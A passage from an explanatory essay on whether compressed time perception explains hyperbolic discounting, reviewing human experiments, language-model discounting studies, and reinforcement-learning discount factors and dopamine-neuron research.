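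Comparing individual students is more informative. Those who compressed time more also discounted differently, but the relationship was weak. The hyperbolic parameter $k$ correlated at −0.28 with the exponent of a student's felt-time curve and at 0.27 with how long the student judged delays to be overall. Each measure accounts for 7–8% of the variation in $k$. Because $k$ measures how steep a hyperbola is, these correlations do little to explain why the discount curve is hyperbolic.

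All of these choices were hypothetical. In *Looking ahead*, Bradford, Dolan and Galizzi (2019) repeated the comparison with 178 people in London who chose between £100 soon and a larger sum up to a year later, with a 5% chance of receiving what they chose. Felt time was again compressed. In the fitted curve, the second half of the year added about a third as much felt time as the first. The curve is a parabola that peaks near 360 days, so it can't be used for longer delays. After correcting for compression, they found that discount rates were roughly constant from one week onwards but still higher for the shortest delays, so compression didn't explain the extra appeal of getting money immediately.

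### A failure to find compression

Camila Agostino and colleagues reported in 2017 that people's average judgements of delays from 3 to 36 months rose linearly with the length of the delay. The Psychonomic Society's *How long till today's cigarette will make me ill?* describes the experiment, in which 35 people marked durations on several kinds of line. A linear function explained 98% of the variance for every kind of line.

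That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If we take 12 evenly spaced delays over the same range and calculate felt time with Kim and Zauberman's exponent of 0.72, a straight line explains 99% of the variance in felt time. The individual results are harder to reconcile with general compression, because only 9 of the 35 people compressed long delays, while 14 judged them linearly and 12 stretched them.

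How people report a delay also affects whether they seem to compress it. Kim (2010), in *Understanding Anticipatory Time Perception in Consumers' Time-Related Decisions*, had students judge delays of 1 to 60 months in five ways. They compressed time on both a fixed line and an extendable one, more so on the fixed line, but not when they gave a number for how long each delay felt. Kim's explanation is that people also compress large numbers, which would hide the compression of time. However, students who answered by turning a virtual knob also compressed the delays, and Kim attributes that to the effort of turning it. Effort could also explain the compression on the extendable line, which students had to lengthen with the arrow keys.

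### Changing how long a delay feels

If felt time affects discounting, making a delay feel longer should make people less patient. Kim, Zauberman and Bettman (2012) tested this with maps in *Space, Time, and Intertemporal Preferences*. In one experiment, students memorised a map and imagined visiting its post office tomorrow and its bookstore in a month. The month felt longer to students whose map put the two buildings far apart, and they then wanted more money to wait a month for a gift certificate unrelated to the map. In another experiment, people imagined collecting a prize at one building today or a larger prize at a near or distant building in three months.

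Kim's dissertation reports a similar effect among heterosexual male students who rated photographs of either lingerie models or landscapes. The table gives the averages for each pair of conditions.

| Comparison | People | How long the delay felt | Payment wanted after the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far or near places on a memorised map | 187 | 70 or 57 mm for one month | $94.53 or $88.08, instead of $75 now |
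| Far or near buildings for the two prizes | 200 | 54 or 45 on a 100-point slider for three months | $263 or $225, instead of $100 now |
| Lingerie models or landscapes | 116 | 3.5 or 2.4 "months" for three months | $96 or $83, instead of $65 now |

The difference in payments was not quite significant in the second experiment (p = 0.1), though it was significant among people who answered the money question first.

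In all three experiments, a statistical analysis found that felt duration accounted for part of the effect on impatience. Its share, calculated from Kim and colleagues' figures, was about a fifth in the first experiment and a third in the second. Imprecise measures of felt time could make these shares too low. But the analysis can't rule out that the maps and photographs changed felt time and impatience separately.

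These experiments also don't test compression itself. The photographs made all delays feel longer without detectably changing the exponent, and each map experiment that measured impatience used only one delay. The results are evidence about how steeply people discount, but not about why discounting is hyperbolic.

Ebert and Prelec (2007), in *The Fragility of Time*, came closer to changing the shape of the curve. In four experiments, they changed how sensitive people were to time. Letting people compare several delays, telling them to consider time, or showing them a visual cue for duration made them more sensitive, while time pressure made them less sensitive. Greater sensitivity reduced discounting of the near future and increased discounting of the far future. It had little effect on how people treated amounts of money.

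We would expect this if people who ignore differences in delay treat near and far outcomes too much alike. But it could happen without any change in how long three years feels, because someone in a hurry may just pay less attention to the delay. More recently, Sirwani, Sokolova and Shu, in *When 'year' feels near*, found that a period feels longer when people read "10 years" than when they read a calendar year such as "2015". The "10 years" wording also gave a product's time-related qualities more influence on people's choices. These studies looked at product choices, including whiskey auctions, rather than discounting.

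### The hyperbolic pattern without the delay

Enke and colleagues removed the delay from their task but kept a similar calculation. In the ordinary version, people compared a later payment, such as $50 in 12 months, with a list of earlier payments that decreased in steps of $2. In the version without a delay, the payment was $50 "shrunk 12 times", by 4% each time, so the correct value was $50 × 0.96¹² = $30.64.

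Five hundred people did both versions, in random order. To avoid carry-over, Enke and colleagues based the main comparison on whichever version each person did first. With real delays, the implied annual discount rate fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year. Without delays, it fell by 4.8 points for every 12 extra shrinking steps, or 86% as much.

Even random mistakes can produce this pattern. Suppose four in five answers are correct and the rest are picked at random from a list that runs from $2 to $50 and averages $26. The average answer is then too low after one step and too high after 84 steps.

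| Times shrunk | Correct value of $50 | Average answer | Implied annual discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $48.00 | $43.60 | 81% |
| 12 | $30.64 | $29.71 | 41% |
| 84 | $1.62 | $6.50 | 25% |

The true rate is 39% in every row. These people would look like hyperbolic discounters even though none of them has a compressed sense of time or anything else.

Enke and colleagues found other signs that mistakes matter. They asked 645 people how certain they were of their answers about delayed money and repeated some of the questions. When people were certain and gave the same answer twice, the discount rate fell only a tenth as much as in the other decisions. In another experiment, they wrote the amounts or the delays as sums that people had to work out within 25 seconds, and choices became more hyperbolic.

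When Enke and colleagues moved both payments four or six months into the future, people became more patient. This effect required a real delay, since adding the same number of shrinking steps to both options had the opposite effect. So people do seem to have some special preference for immediate money, which fits what Bradford and colleagues found after correcting for felt time.

The results show that people can produce a hyperbolic pattern without misjudging time, but felt time could still affect choices when there is a delay. Compression of numbers could also play a role, since "12 months" and "shrunk 12 times" contain the same 12, and someone with a compressed sense of number might underreact to both. However, number compression wouldn't by itself explain why writing the same amount as a sum makes choices more hyperbolic.

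People's answers with and without delays correlated at 0.34, after allowing for differences between questions. Differences between people in the no-delay task must come from mistakes, and some of the same mistakes probably affect their answers about delays. But the correlation accounts for only about 12% of the variation, and some of the correlation could reflect habits in using the lists, such as switching near the middle.

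### Weighing amount and delay separately

Discount functions assume that people combine each amount with its delay and then compare the results. Amasino, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Amount and time exert independent influences on intertemporal choice*, found that most people seem to compare the amounts and the delays separately. They offered real money after delays of up to a year, tracked people's eye movements and fitted models of how evidence builds up before a choice. The model with separate comparisons fitted better for 107 of 117 people in the first sample and 99 of 100 in the second.

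How strongly amounts influenced a person's choices was almost unrelated to how strongly delays did, with correlations of 0.02 and 0.07. Two people can therefore have the same discount rate for different reasons. One may care little about delays, while the other cares a lot about amounts. The most patient people mostly compared the amounts and largely ignored the delays.

Comparing delays separately from amounts is compatible with a compressed time scale, as Killeen's subtraction model shows. But the results make it harder to infer from people's patience how long a delay feels to them. Someone who hardly looks at the delay may choose the later payment even if the delay doesn't feel short. Amasino and colleagues' measure of the influence of delay also combines how long the wait feels with how much the person minds waiting.

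### Cause or shared cause?

The best reading of these experiments is that felt time has a small effect on impatience, and that the hyperbolic shape of discounting comes largely from a cause that also affects judgements of felt time. People who respond too little to differences between stated delays will place their marks for 3 and 36 months too close together and ask for payments that are too similar. Compressed marks would then accompany hyperbolic choices without causing them. This would explain why correcting for felt time works well on average but only weakly predicts individual differences.

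The map experiments are the main reason to think that felt time has some effect of its own. A stronger test, which none of these studies ran, would have the same people mark how long delays feel, choose between delayed payments, and value payments that shrink without delay. If felt time has a separate effect, the marks should still predict hyperbolic choices among people who make similar mistakes in the no-delay task.

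### From a few years to a century

Most of these experiments use delays of three years or less. Enke and colleagues asked about money up to seven years away, but the payments had to be hypothetical. *Willing to wait* measured felt time using a version of the line task with delays from one week to ten years.

Two studies asked about times several decades away, but neither measured discounting at that range. Kim and colleagues asked 74 people how far away retirement at 65 felt. Imagining retirement in a distant city made it feel further away to people of about 22, who were 43 years from retirement, but had no significant effect at 34 or 45. In *Your Space or Mine?*, people marked birthdays on a line and left less space between their 8th and 9th birthdays, and between their 58th and 59th, than between their last birthday and their next. This suggests that years far from the present take up less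 space, whether they are in the past or the future, but two future points can't show whether the scale is logarithmic.

None of these experiments included delays longer than a lifetime or benefits to future generations, and the curves give very different weights when extended that far. Suppose someone discounts felt time at 3% a year, and the first year feels like one year. If Kim and Zauberman's exponent of 0.72 held for a century, 100 years would feel like 27.5, and an outcome 100 years away would get a weight of 0.44. The weight would be 0.05 with no compression and 0.87 with the logarithmic curve from the earlier example.

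## How do language models weigh delayed outcomes?

Language models can look several times more patient than people or much less patient, depending on the model and how researchers ask. Nearly all the evidence comes from choices about money over months or a few years, so we can infer very little from it about how models would weigh harm to other people in the far future.

### Does a hyperbolic curve mean that a model cares about the future?

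Mazeika, Yin and colleagues report the best-known result in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They offered models a choice between $1,000 now and 0.5 to 30 times as much after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the multiple at which a model was indifferent between the two and took its inverse as the weight of delayed money. A model indifferent between $1,000 now and $2,000 in a year, for example, gives money in a year a weight of 0.5.

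A hyperbola closely fit the weights GPT-4o gave to delayed outcomes, while an exponential curve fit them poorly. In larger models, the hyperbolic fit improved and the exponential fit worsened. Mazeika and colleagues infer that larger models "place considerable weight on future value", because hyperbolic discounting gives more weight to long-term outcomes than exponential discounting does.

That inference depends on confusing the shape of a discount curve with its height. A hyperbolic curve that falls to 0.5 after one year falls to 0.17 after five years, the longest delay in their test, while an exponential curve at 3% a year falls only to 0.86. The hyperbolic curve becomes the higher of the two only after more than 170 years.

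Choices between sums of money are also a poor guide to how much an agent cares about the future. Someone who can earn 5% interest should take $1,000 now over $1,200 in five years, even if they care equally about their present and future welfare.

Mazeika and colleagues excluded models whose choices didn't produce a consistent discount curve, so the trend with scale describes only models that already behave somewhat like discounters. The trend is still some evidence against random mistakes as the main cause of the hyperbolic pattern. Such mistakes can make an exponential discounter look hyperbolic, as they did in the example based on Enke and colleagues' task. But larger models gave more consistent answers in Mazeika and colleagues' other tests, so if mistakes were the main cause, the pattern should have weakened with scale.

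### How steeply do models discount?

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave four models a standard 27-question survey, the Kirby questionnaire, in which each question offers a smaller sum today or a larger one after a delay of up to about six months. Scoring the answers gives the parameter $k$ in the hyperbola $1/(1+kt)$. It was 0.0025 per day for Qwen3-4B and 0.0016 for Qwen3-8B, a Gemini model and a Claude model, compared with 0.013 for people in an earlier study. (With only 27 questions, the survey can yield only a limited set of values, which may be why three models share one.)

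They then tested the two Qwen models with a second method, which kept the immediate sum fixed and searched for the delayed sum, up to 20 times as large, at which the model switched its choice. The table compares the two methods and extends each rate to 100 years.

| Who and how | $k$ per day | Weight at 1 year | Weight at 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, survey | 0.013 | 0.17 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3-4B, survey | 0.0025 | 0.52 | 0.011 |
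| Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude, survey | 0.0016 | 0.63 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-4B, search (median) | 0.018 | 0.13 | 0.0015 |
| Qwen3-8B, search (median) | 0.057 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |

On the survey, both Qwen models look much more patient than people, but in the search they look less patient than the people who took the survey. The answers behind these medians also vary a lot. The search found a switching point for Qwen3-8B on only 8 of the 27 questions. When Qwen3-4B had to reason before answering, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week, citing possible inflation.

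Another reason the weights at 100 years are unreliable is that we can't tell from answers about six months which curve to extend. An exponential curve that meets the hyperbola with $k = 0.0016$ at 186 days stays within one percentage point of it until then. At 100 years, the hyperbola gives a weight of 0.017 and the exponential gives less than $10^{-22}$.

How the models compare with people depends on which people we choose. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) cites a meta-analysis of experiments that puts adults' average discount rate at about 33% a year, equivalent to a weight of about 0.75 after one year. All four models' survey rates are higher than this average. Both comparisons are imperfect because people's rates tend to be higher over short delays, and the survey uses only short ones.

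Two studies found older models impatient. In one, *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 22 languages to choose between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger number up to three years later. GPT-3.5 chose the later reward about 22% of the time whether the implied interest rate was 5% or 200% a year, so no ordinary discount function describes its choices. GPT-4 responded to the interest rate, but its discount rate was roughly 170% to 220% a year, or about 120% to 150% when it explained its reasoning first. The human studies that Goli and Singh use for comparison all found rates below 100%.

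Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, tested the longest delays, offering models a choice between a smaller sum now and $1,000 after one month to 50 years. Only three of nine models passed a check that required their valuations to fall steadily with delay, and all three discounted more steeply than people. The check may have biased this result, because a model that didn't discount at all would have failed it if Ross and colleagues applied it strictly.

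### Choosing before a deadline

Discounting tasks have no correct answer unless a deadline rules out one of the options. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a payment of $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. Most prompts also included a deadline for judging the outcome. If that deadline was one, two or five years away, only the six-month payment would arrive in time. The table shows how often four of the models chose the ten-year payment.

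| Deadline | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Qwen3-4B | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 99% | 94% | 88% |
| 1 year | 47% | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 50% | 82% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 53% | 92% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 years | 100% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% |

About half the time, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the small model in which the researchers had located temporal preference, chose a payment that would come too late. It nearly always picked whichever option was listed first, so when the researchers swapped the order, it chose the same payment at most 6% of the time for these deadlines. The leading models in the test, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, answered 95% to 100% of these questions correctly.

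The Claude models' choices flip abruptly at ten years, which leads Rios-Sialer and colleagues to attribute the models' success to a crude rule, "under 10 years means short-term". But the larger payment also arrives at ten years, so a model that reasoned perfectly would flip there too. Better evidence for a crude rule is that the smaller Claude models, unlike Claude Opus 4.7, started to follow the order of the options at 20 and 50 years. Moving the later payment to seven years would settle whether the models use this rule, since a model that compares dates should then flip at seven.

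The prompts without a deadline offer a check on the survey rates. With $k = 0.0025$ per day, $20,000 in six months is worth about $13,700 now and $100,000 in ten years about $9,900, so the survey rate predicts that Qwen3-4B will take the smaller payment. It chose the $100,000 about 97% of the time. The size of the sums may explain some of this, because people discount larger sums less steeply and models might too. Still, the survey rate already predicts the wrong choice at ten years, which is a reason to doubt its predictions at 100.

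Of the four models, only GPT-5.4 made choices that depended strongly on the size of the payment when there was no deadline. It chose $100,000 in ten years 62.5% of the time and the two larger sums every time. Waiting for the $100,000 is the better choice at discount rates below about 18% a year, so GPT-5.4's rate in this task was probably near or below that.

### Do these choices express a stable preference?

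Several results are hard to describe as discounting of any kind. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, varied the delay $d$ and the premium $r$, the proportion by which the later payment exceeds the earlier one, and fitted

$$P_{\text{later}} = \sigma(b_0 + b_d\,d + b_p\,r)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A discounter should have a negative $b_d$ and a positive $b_p$, so that longer waits require larger premiums. For Qwen3-4B with step-by-step reasoning switched on, the fit went the other way, and longer waits required smaller premiums. Neither a compressed nor a linear sense of time predicts this, because both make a longer delay feel longer. The larger Qwen3-8B did demand more for longer waits, though it discounted only weakly over short ones.

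Small changes to the prompt can also matter more than the delay. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to choose between 20 cents in four weeks and a smaller or equal sum in one week. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini moved almost from one end of the scale to the other depending on whether they were told to be future-oriented or present-oriented. The other ten moved much less, and some, including GPT-4o, moved in the opposite direction from the instruction. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini were also more willing to wait when they played a finance minister and less willing in an imagined disaster. No model's choices clearly depended on whether it was told it lived in Iran, Europe or the United States.

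This task is too coarse to measure ordinary patience. Its smallest nonzero premium is one cent on 19 cents over three weeks, or about 140% a year. Models that discounted at 3% and 100% a year would give the same answer.

The order of the options can make a model appear to have a moderate preference. In Rios-Sialer and colleagues' prompts without a deadline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the later payment 55% of the time overall, but 94% of the time when the sooner option was listed first and 17% when it was listed second.

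A study of risk suggests why discount rates in particular might be unstable. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose between assets with different returns and risks. The models ranked the assets consistently, but the strength of their preferences changed when an asset moved to another position in the list or when an obviously worse third asset appeared. These changes affected choices only when a model was close to indifferent. Researchers estimate discount rates from indifference points, where these effects should distort choices most. A model may therefore reliably prefer $500,000 in ten years to $20,000 in six months without having a stable discount rate.

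### Preference or imitation?

Language models are trained on a lot of text about discounting, including descriptions of these experiments, so their answers may reproduce what researchers have reported about people. When Mazyaki and colleagues asked DeepSeek why it had switched to the later payment at 14 cents, its reply described people as hyperbolic discounters, mentioned the economist David Laibson, and attributed the choice to an estimate of a plausible human response. When asked again, it switched at 16 cents and described both answers as within the normal human range. A Qwen model gave a similar explanation.

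Models' explanations of their choices are weak evidence, because a model can produce them after the fact. DeepSeek's explanation cited a calculation that put the increase from 14 cents to 20 at about 30%, which it described as a common threshold, but the increase is 43%. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also found explanations that contradicted the choice. In one case, Qwen3-4B's explanation favored $14 today, but the model then chose $280 in 19 days.

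The imitation account explains why the hyperbola fits larger models better, since they should have learned the published findings better. It can also explain some odd results with personas. When the Qwen models played heroin patients, their survey discount rates rose about 1.6-fold, in line with the roughly twofold difference between patients and other people in the original study. But when Qwen3-8B reasoned aloud in that role, it often chose the delayed reward and mentioned building better habits in recovery. It seems to have drawn on a different body of writing about addiction.

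Goli and Singh found that GPT-4 was slightly more patient when prompted in languages that can describe the future in the present tense, such as German and Mandarin, as published studies have found for speakers of those languages. The model might have learned this pattern from how people write in each language, without drawing on that research.

If models copy people, though, they do it selectively. GPT-4 reproduced the difference between languages but discounted far more steeply than people do. Leng and Nguyen, in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, report that models show familiar human biases about risk and delay, but that steering them towards risk aversion made them less patient, whereas more risk-averse people tend to be more patient. A model that had learned the famous findings without the psychology behind them might behave like this. (Steering a single model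 is not quite the same as comparing different people, so the two results may not be in conflict.)

A model that imitates human impatience will still give impatient advice, so whether the impatience is imitated makes little difference to a user asking about savings. It matters more for the far future, because there is no comparable body of experiments on how people trade off outcomes centuries apart. If a model is imitating, its hyperbolic answers about money reflect what its training texts say about money, and its choices about the next century would depend on other texts, perhaps including philosophers' arguments against discounting welfare at all. Imitation also makes hyperbolic choices weaker evidence of a logarithmic sense of time, since a model can reproduce the human discount curve without representing time logarithmically.

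### Lives and longer delays

None of these studies asked models to trade off lives, health or environmental damage at different dates. *The Paradox of Doom* cites research finding that people are less patient about health than about money, so the rates for money may not carry over. The longest delay for any payment was 50 years. The newest models in the discounting and deadline tests, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, are no longer the strongest available.

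Mazeika and colleagues measured how models value different numbers of lives, though without delays. A logarithmic curve, $U(N) = a\ln N + b$, often fitted the results very well. Taken at face value, this curve could lead a model to neglect the far future even if it didn't discount at all, because much of the case for caring about distant centuries depends on how many people may live in them.

But the curve may partly reflect how precisely the model distinguishes quantities. Mazeika and colleagues infer values from how reliably a model picks one option over another. A model whose goal was always to save as many lives as possible could produce the same logarithmic curve if it made more mistakes comparing 100 lives with 110 than 10 with 20.

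Choices in longer tasks are similarly ambiguous, because an agent that ignores a distant consequence may give it little weight or may not have looked that far ahead. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore fits a discount factor and a separate parameter for limited planning. The survey questions avoid this ambiguity by stating both outcomes, so they can't show whether a model would think of a distant outcome on its own.

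Researchers could test valuation directly by asking a model how many deaths prevented in 100 years are as good as 100 deaths prevented in 10 years, with both outcomes certain. The answer should be 100 if the model doesn't discount, about 1,430 if it discounts at 3% a year, and about 870 if it follows the hyperbola with $k = 0.0016$ per day. Researchers would need to swap the order of the options and keep the numbers of lives similar across questions. They could also ask the model what most people would choose and what a moral philosopher would recommend. If the model's own answer moved with one of those predictions whenever the wording changed, imitation would be the more likely explanation.

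## Do reinforcement learning agents represent distant rewards less precisely?

Many reinforcement learning agents represent distant rewards less precisely, but usually because they discount those rewards, not because they compress time. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect rewards, such as points in a game. For each situation, a typical agent learns to predict a single number, the total reward still to come, with later rewards counting for less. When a distant reward adds less to this number than the network's typical error, the prediction is a poor guide to whether the reward exists or when it will arrive.

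### Discount factors and effective horizons

An agent's designer picks a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its size. These weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) calls this sum the effective horizon. When γ is close to 1, a reward at that distance still counts for about 37% of its size, so the horizon isn't a cutoff.

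| γ | Effective horizon | Weight at 100 steps | Weight at 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 25 steps | 0.017 | $2 \times 10^{-18}$ |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.997 | 333 steps | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.90 | 0.37 |

The time an agent's effective horizon covers depends on the length of each step. Agents that play Atari games usually act about 15 times a second, so 1,000 steps take just over a minute. If an agent took one step a day, a discount factor of γ = 0.99 would give a reward in a year a weight of 0.026 and a reward in a century a weight of about $10^{-159}$. The same agent would need a γ of about 0.99997 for an effective horizon of a century.

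The exponential shape comes from the usual learning rule, temporal-difference learning. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ and receives a reward $r$, it adjusts its estimate $V$ of the reward to come:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Here α is the learning rate. Each step back from the reward multiplies the estimate by γ once more. The network's internal representation of delay might be logarithmic, but to fit these targets its outputs would still have to fall exponentially with delay.

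The discount factor γ doesn't have to reflect what the designer cares about. In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) point out that designers often want the highest undiscounted score and add γ only to make learning easier. A longer horizon doesn't always help. When Samiei and colleagues scattered 40 rewards over a grid, the best effective horizon was about 16 steps if the rewards were clustered and 32 if they were spread out.

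In another of their examples, one path gives a reward of 10 immediately, and the other gives 0, then 50, then −50. The second path has a discounted value of $50\gamma - 50\gamma^2$, which exceeds 10 only if γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. An agent with γ = 0.5 therefore takes the second path. An agent with γ = 0.1 avoids it because it gives the 50 so little weight, and an agent with γ = 0.9 avoids it because of the loss that follows. Making a short-sighted agent slightly more far-sighted can therefore lead it to choose a path with a lower total reward.

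Exponential discounting also affects which delays an agent can tell apart. Suppose γ is 0.99 and two rewards of 1 have delays that differ by 10%. Their discounted values differ by 0.009 for delays of 10 and 11 steps, by 0.035 for 100 and 110, and by 0.00003 for 1,000 and 1,100. A network with errors of about 0.01 could reliably distinguish only the middle pair. Under Weber's law, all three pairs would be equally easy to distinguish.

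### Compressing values instead of time

Several reinforcement learning systems do use logarithms or similar curves, but they apply them to the size of the predicted reward and not to its delay. Rewards differ enormously between games, and very large targets can make training unstable. Earlier agents dealt with this by clipping every reward to between −1 and 1. In a bowling game, as Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018) note in *Observe and Look Further*, that removes any reason to prefer hitting ten pins over hitting one. They instead trained the network to predict a transformed value:

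$$h(z) = \operatorname{sign}(z)\left(\sqrt{|z|+1}-1\right) + 0.01z$$

DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and practises inside it, uses a logarithmic version called symlog. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, define it as

$$\operatorname{symlog}(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x|+1)$$

Both curves always rise and can be inverted, so they keep options in the same order and the agent can recover the original values. But they change the distances between options.

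| Two options worth | Plain difference | After the square-root transform | After symlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 100 and 110 | 10 | 0.59 | 0.09 |

Symlog changes which errors training penalises most. Plain squared error penalises predicting 110 instead of 100 a hundred times as heavily as predicting 2 instead of 1. After symlog, it penalises the second error about 18 times as heavily as the first.

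Since discounting makes distant rewards small, we might expect symlog to help the network keep track of them. However, symlog is almost linear near zero, so a value of 0.00004 stays 0.00004. Van Seijen and colleagues use a mapping that does stretch out tiny values:

$$f(x) = c\,\ln(x + \gamma^k) + d$$

where $c$, $d$ and $k$ are constants. A reward of 1 in $t$ steps has a value of $\gamma^t$, and $\ln \gamma^t = t \ln \gamma$, which is a straight line in $t$. With γ = 0.96, one more step of delay lowers the plain value by 0.027 at 10 steps but by only 0.0007 at 100. The logarithm falls by 0.04 in both cases. Compressing the values therefore spaces the delays *linearly*. This works only up to about $k$ steps, beyond which the constant $\gamma^k$ swamps the value and delays blur together.

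Van Seijen and colleagues wanted to find out why agents with low discount factors learn badly when rewards are rare. On a chain of 50 states, multiplying the rewards by 100 didn't help, so small absolute differences in value between actions were not the cause. Adding 100 to every action's value did no harm, which ruled out small relative differences too. They concluded that the agents learned badly because the gap in value between the best and second-best actions varied too much from state to state. Mapping the values to a logarithmic scale evens out these gaps, and it solved the problem on the chain. In a search over six Atari games, the best discount factor was 0.96 with the mapping and 0.99 without it. The mapping let a more short-sighted agent perform well, though they suspect that other effects contributed.

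When outcomes are uncertain, even an invertible transform can change an agent's choices. Suppose a gamble pays 0 or 100 with equal odds, for an average of 50. The average of the two symlog values is 2.31, which converts back to about 9, so an agent that averaged this way would prefer a guaranteed 10 to the gamble. It would underestimate an uncertain loss of 100 just as badly. Pohlen and colleagues prove that their transform preserves the best policy only when outcomes are deterministic. Van Seijen and colleagues reduce the bias by doing part of the averaging before they take the logarithm. For rewards and returns, DreamerV3 predicts probabilities for a set of exponentially spaced values, then averages those values on the original scale.

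Neither transform determines how far ahead the agent looks. Pohlen and colleagues raised the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.999, which they credit to a separate training term that keeps learning stable. DreamerV3 uses γ = 0.997 and simulates only 16 steps ahead. If rewards arrive at a constant rate, those 16 steps carry less than 5% of the total weight. The remaining weight falls on later rewards, which a second network estimates as a single total without separating them by time step.

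### Agents with many discount factors

A single discounted value doesn't separate a reward's size from its delay. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 in 20 steps has the same value as a reward of 1.22 now. An agent that also learns values with γ = 0.99 can tell them apart, because the delayed reward is then worth 8.18 and the immediate one is still worth 1.22. The ratio of the delayed reward's two values is $(0.9/0.99)^t$, where $t$ is the delay, so it gives $t = 20$ whatever the reward's size. In simulations, Masset, Tano and colleagues found that agents with three discount factors could learn to report a reward's timing independently of its size (*Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, 2025).

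An agent can also combine such values to discount hyperbolically. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, modelled an agent as a collection of "micro-agents", each with its own exponential rate, and found that the whole behaved like a hyperbolic discounter. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, did the same with a deep network that learns several values at once. Averaging $\gamma^{kt}$ evenly over γ from 0 to 1 gives the same hyperbola as Sozou's average over unknown hazard rates:

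$$\int_0^1 \gamma^{kt}\,d\gamma = \left[\frac{\gamma^{kt+1}}{kt+1}\right]_0^1 = \frac{1}{1+kt}$$

No part of this calculation compresses time.

The weight on distant rewards depends on values of γ very close to 1, which can make learning unstable, so Fedus and colleagues set a maximum. If the average stops at $\gamma_{\max}$, the weight on a reward $t$ steps away becomes $\gamma_{\max}^{kt+1}/(1+kt)$. With $k = 1$ and a maximum of 0.99, this is about 10% below the hyperbolic weight at 10 steps, and at 1,000 steps it is 0.00000004 instead of 0.001. The agent therefore discounts roughly hyperbolically at first, but almost exponentially beyond its longest effective horizon.

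Fedus and colleagues tested the method on a task where the agent chose among several paths. Path $i$ gave a reward of $i$ after $i^2$ steps, and a hidden hazard, different in each episode, could end the episode early. With the right distribution of hazards, the hyperbolic agent estimated the paths' values with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for agents with a single discount factor. One of the single-discount agents, with γ = 0.975, still picked the best path.

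On Atari, the hyperbolic agent beat a strong baseline in 14 of 19 games. An agent that learned values for several horizons but acted on only one of them did nearly as well, so most of the benefit came from this learning and little from hyperbolic choices. Samiei and colleagues let an agent learn how much weight to give each discount factor in each situation. In small grid worlds it adapted to three tasks in a row, although on the third task the weights settled on poor discount factors in about half of the runs.

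### Dopamine neurons with different horizons

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain seem to signal the error in a reward prediction, which is the term in square brackets in the learning rule. Two papers in *Nature* in June 2025 reported that some of these neurons discount future rewards more steeply than others.

Masset and colleagues recorded 50 dopamine neurons in eight mice. Each of four odours signalled that water would arrive after a different delay: 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. Neurons responded less to odours that signalled longer delays, and the response fell much faster with delay in some neurons than in others. An exponential curve fit individual neurons' responses better than a hyperbola. Using the neurons' different discount rates, they could decode the expected time of the reward from the population's response to the odour. The decoding was worse when they assumed that all the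 neurons shared one average rate. A neuron's discount rate in this task also correlated with its rate in a second task, which suggests that the rate is a lasting property of the cell.

In the other study, *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025) identified 43 dopamine neurons in six mice. The neurons differed in how steeply they discounted delayed rewards and in which reward sizes they responded to. Using 450 milliseconds of activity after a cue, the team could reconstruct a map of how likely rewards of different sizes were at different times. Sousa (2024) describes the underlying model as an efficient code that adapts to the statistics of the environment.

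The differences also seem to depend on location in the brain. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that in the rat striatum, one of the main areas that receive dopamine, dopamine signals discount future rewards faster in the dorsolateral part than in the ventral part.

A population of exponential discounters encodes a Laplace transform of future reward, much as temporal context cells are thought to encode one of the past. In both cases, the transform alone doesn't make the timeline logarithmic. The mouse data also provide little evidence about fine resolution, because Masset and colleagues made each delay 2.5 times as long as the one before. The results do suggest how animals could make hyperbolic choices without any distortion of time.

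### Networks built with a compressed timeline

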